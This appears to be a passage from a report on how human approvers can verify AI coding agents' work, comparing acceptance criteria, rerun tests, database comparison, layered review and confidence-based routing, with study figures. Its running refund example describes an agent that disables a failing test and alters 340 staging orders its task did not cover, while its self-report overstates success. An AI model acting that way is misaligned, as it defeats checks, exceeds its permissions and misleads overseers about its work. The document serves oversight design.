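Software can list the agent's unsuccessful searches from the log, with the search term and the folders covered. This list helps the approver check an agent's claim that nothing else uses a function. For example, a search for `deliveryCharge` finds nothing in a project that spells it `delivery_charge`. If the log shows no search, the approver can run one in seconds.

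Claims about what an agent didn't do need similar care. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count "I did not modify the config" as supported if no logged action touches that file. But the agent could have changed the file through a script whose logged command doesn't name it.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Acceptance criteria are conditions that the finished work must meet. For the refund repair, the shop could have written three before the agent started:

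- All 48 existing payment tests still run and pass.
- Refunds work on orders with no recorded discount.
- The agent changes code only, not data.

Anyone could write the rules about existing tests and data without understanding the bug, but only someone who remembers the old orders could write the rule about missing discounts. An approver who waits until the agent has finished may choose criteria that the work already meets.

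Wang and colleagues also had their AI annotator estimate which safeguards would have addressed the error in each of the 95 failed runs. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored would have done so in an estimated 74% of the runs, setting the terms of the task at the start in 67%, human review in 33%, and tests in 21%. Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards in place, so the figures are informed guesses. Tests may have scored low because many of the tasks were general questions.

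Jarmak argues that an agent's self-report should only mark work as ready for checking, and that marking it complete should require independently observed evidence. In one set of trials in her review, a model submitted work every time, but only 44% of its submissions solved the task according to an external check.

People have to think criteria through before they have seen a result, and criteria can't cover a problem nobody foresees. They are also harder to write for some kinds of work. A company can require a letter to state the correct refund and promise nothing outside its policy, but it can't define tact as precisely.

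### Running the tests and redoing part of the work

The approver can also take the agent's code, restore the original test files and run them in a clean copy of the project. In the refund example, the second test would run again and crash on the blank discount. This takes a few minutes of computer time, and software can do it for every pull request, whether or not the approver suspects a problem. When a task requires a change to an old test, the approver has to judge that change separately.

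The original tests wouldn't catch the fault in the delivery example. An approver who knew that the shop refuses some addresses could write a test for it in minutes.

For a critical calculation, the approver can write their own version without copying the agent's and compare the results. Running a ten-line refund calculation beside the agent's on a copy of 1,000 live orders would soon expose the crash. Like double data entry, this method misses errors that both versions share.

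In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 20.5% said they would rewrite some or all of the logic to verify a non-trivial change written by AI, compared with 11.1% for one written by a human. Only 15.0% would trust the AI's output because its tests passed. Respondents chose about three kinds of check whether an AI or a human wrote the change, so they seem to check AI code differently rather than do many more checks. The survey doesn't show which checks catch the most faults.

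### Inspecting what the agent changed

The shop could copy the staging database before the agent starts and compare the copy with the database afterwards. The comparison would show that 340 orders had changed. Since the task was only to repair code, no orders should have changed, and an approver could see that something was wrong without understanding the refund calculation.

If other developers use the same database, they may have caused some of the differences. Giving the agent its own copy solves this and protects everyone else's data, although copying a large database can be expensive. On a live system, the comparison would come too late to prevent harm. A login that could read orders but not alter them would have stopped the command at action 46.

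This kind of check also works well outside software development. Someone who oversees an agent's payments can look at the bank's list of transfers instead of the agent's summary. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that checking beliefs against the environment would have reached the error in 43% of failed runs. But no run in their sample changed a shared or outside system, so the figure is weak evidence about cases like the altered orders.

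### Smaller changes and layered review

An approver with ten minutes can check a 50-line change more closely than a 500-line one. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 57.7% said the size of a change affects their initial trust in AI-written code, and 45.0% said the same of human-written code.

Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, worked with 17 practitioners to design a way of reviewing large changes by agents. Seven of them returned for a second workshop to sketch the tools they wanted. The resulting workflow has three levels:

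| Level | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Overview | Diagrams of the change and an AI-written tour of it |
| File analysis | A risk rating for each file, an AI reviewer's verdict shown as traffic lights, and limits on what the agent may do |
| Code snippets | The change divided into "chunks", with risk ratings for individual lines |

The workshop participants proposed basing the risk ratings on the project's history, so that a change to a rarely edited file would be rated riskier. These ratings would give the reviewer a warning that doesn't depend on the agent. The tour and the traffic lights are more AI-generated text, and the researchers acknowledge this weakness in the AI verdicts.

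A chunk is the smallest set of changes that someone can apply without breaking the program or its tests. In the refund example, the repair and the line that disables the second test would have to go in the same chunk, because the repair alone makes that test fail. Seeing them together might prompt the approver to ask why a refund repair needs a disabled test. Splitting the change into chunks wouldn't reveal the altered orders, because they aren't in any file.

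The researchers evaluated the design by showing an animated demonstration to 43 software professionals, who gave the three levels average ratings of 3.50 to 3.91 out of 5. Sixty-three percent expected the tool to reduce their overall review effort, and 52% expected to spend less effort judging whether code was trustworthy. Nobody used it to review a real change, so the study doesn't show whether it saves time or catches faults. In the earlier experiments on AI explanations and displays, people's preferences and confidence were poor predictors of how well they judged.

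### Choosing which cases a person reviews

A company can also save time by having people review only the riskier cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital patients' records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Cases below a confidence cut-off would go to a human reviewer.

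The researchers calculated the reliability of the whole arrangement as

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

Half of the cases were used to choose each system's cut-off, and the other half to test it. A system passed only if the test showed with 95% confidence that the arrangement was at least 76% reliable.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
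|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that would still pass | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet needed less review because its confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 (counting ties as half). Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore need quite different amounts of human work.

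Comparisons at a single target can be misleading, though. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, but Qwen needed human review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%. This was because Qwen's nearest available cut-off sent many more cases to people than the target required.

No person reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would decide 90% of them correctly, however hard they were. According to the published figures, verdicts that skipped review were wrong about 16% of the time for Sonnet and 22% for GPT-5.4. Raising the target to 85% would have sent more than 90% of cases to a person for every system, partly because of the assumed 90% reviewer accuracy.

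The method also relies on the agent's own report of its confidence. The refund agent might well have reported high confidence, and its change would then have skipped review. A company can avoid this by sending a change to a person whenever the log shows certain events, such as a disabled test or a command that alters a database. These rules depend on what the agent did, but they catch only the events somebody thought to list.

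### Finding the two faults in the refund example

Different measures would expose the disabled test and the altered orders:

| Measure | Disabled test | Altered staging orders | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| External log | Yes, if someone finds action 38 | Yes, if someone finds action 46 | Reading 2,500 lines |
| Claims linked to evidence | Yes, only 47 of 48 tests ran | Only if the link also covers the data | Building the links |
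| List of assumptions | Only if the agent mentions it | Only if the agent mentions it | A few minutes' reading |
| Criteria set in advance | Yes, if someone checks that every old test runs | Yes, if someone checks that no data changed | Thought before the work starts |
| Original tests run by the approver | Yes, the test runs and crashes | No | A few minutes of computer time |
| Partial reimplementation | No, but it can expose the crash | No | Perhaps an hour of the approver's time |
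| Database comparison | No | Yes, 340 orders changed | A copy of the database |
| Smaller changes | Easier to notice in the diff | No | Extra work to divide the task |
| Review based on stated confidence | Only if the agent is unsure | Only if the agent is unsure | Reviewing the uncertain cases |

Running the original tests and comparing the database would expose both faults without anyone reading the log. The failed test would also help explain the altered orders, because it crashes on the same blank discount.

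### Planting faults to test the reviewers

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch faults by planting known ones in copies of real agent changes. The planted faults should resemble ones that have caused trouble before, including some that the diff doesn't show. Each planted change needs a realistic self-report and log, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. The company should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, block the planted changes from release, and reveal each fault soon after the reviewer decides.

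Waiting for enough natural faults to measure a reviewer's detection rate would take too long. Jarmak illustrates the problem with 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A representative sample of 100 contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. But planting too many faults would distort the result, because a reviewer who expects a fault in every third change will look harder than usual.

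Suppose a company plants 100 faults over a year and its automated checks stop 40. Reviewers see the other 60 and catch 24, so 36 faults get through instead of the 60 that would have without review. Reviewers therefore catch 40% of the faults they see, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 52%. The company also needs to measure how many good changes reviewers reject and how long they take.

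The approval software could record whether each reviewer opened the diff and the test results. Approvals by people who opened neither would give a rough minimum for c, the share of cases in which the checker adopts the agent's view. The company could then give the claim links or the database comparison to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and see whether they catch more errors.

Planted faults can't show how review affects the people who submit the work. Some nurses checked less carefully when they knew a colleague would look next, and developers may do the same with an agent's changes. To measure this, a company could randomly exempt some low-risk changes from human review, tell their developers in advance, and compare later faults and reversals with those of similar changes that people reviewed. Serious faults are rare, so this could take thousands of changes.

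The test should also cover what happens after a rejection. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection without blocking the action. The company can check for this by rejecting a planted change and then trying to merge it.

It isn't clear whether anyone has published a trial comparing outcomes with and without human review in an organisation's everyday agent work. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands comes close, but it took place in a practice environment and measured whether testers refused the command, not whether approval reduced faults in real projects. Dissanayake and colleagues also tested people on known defects, but in short programming exercises.
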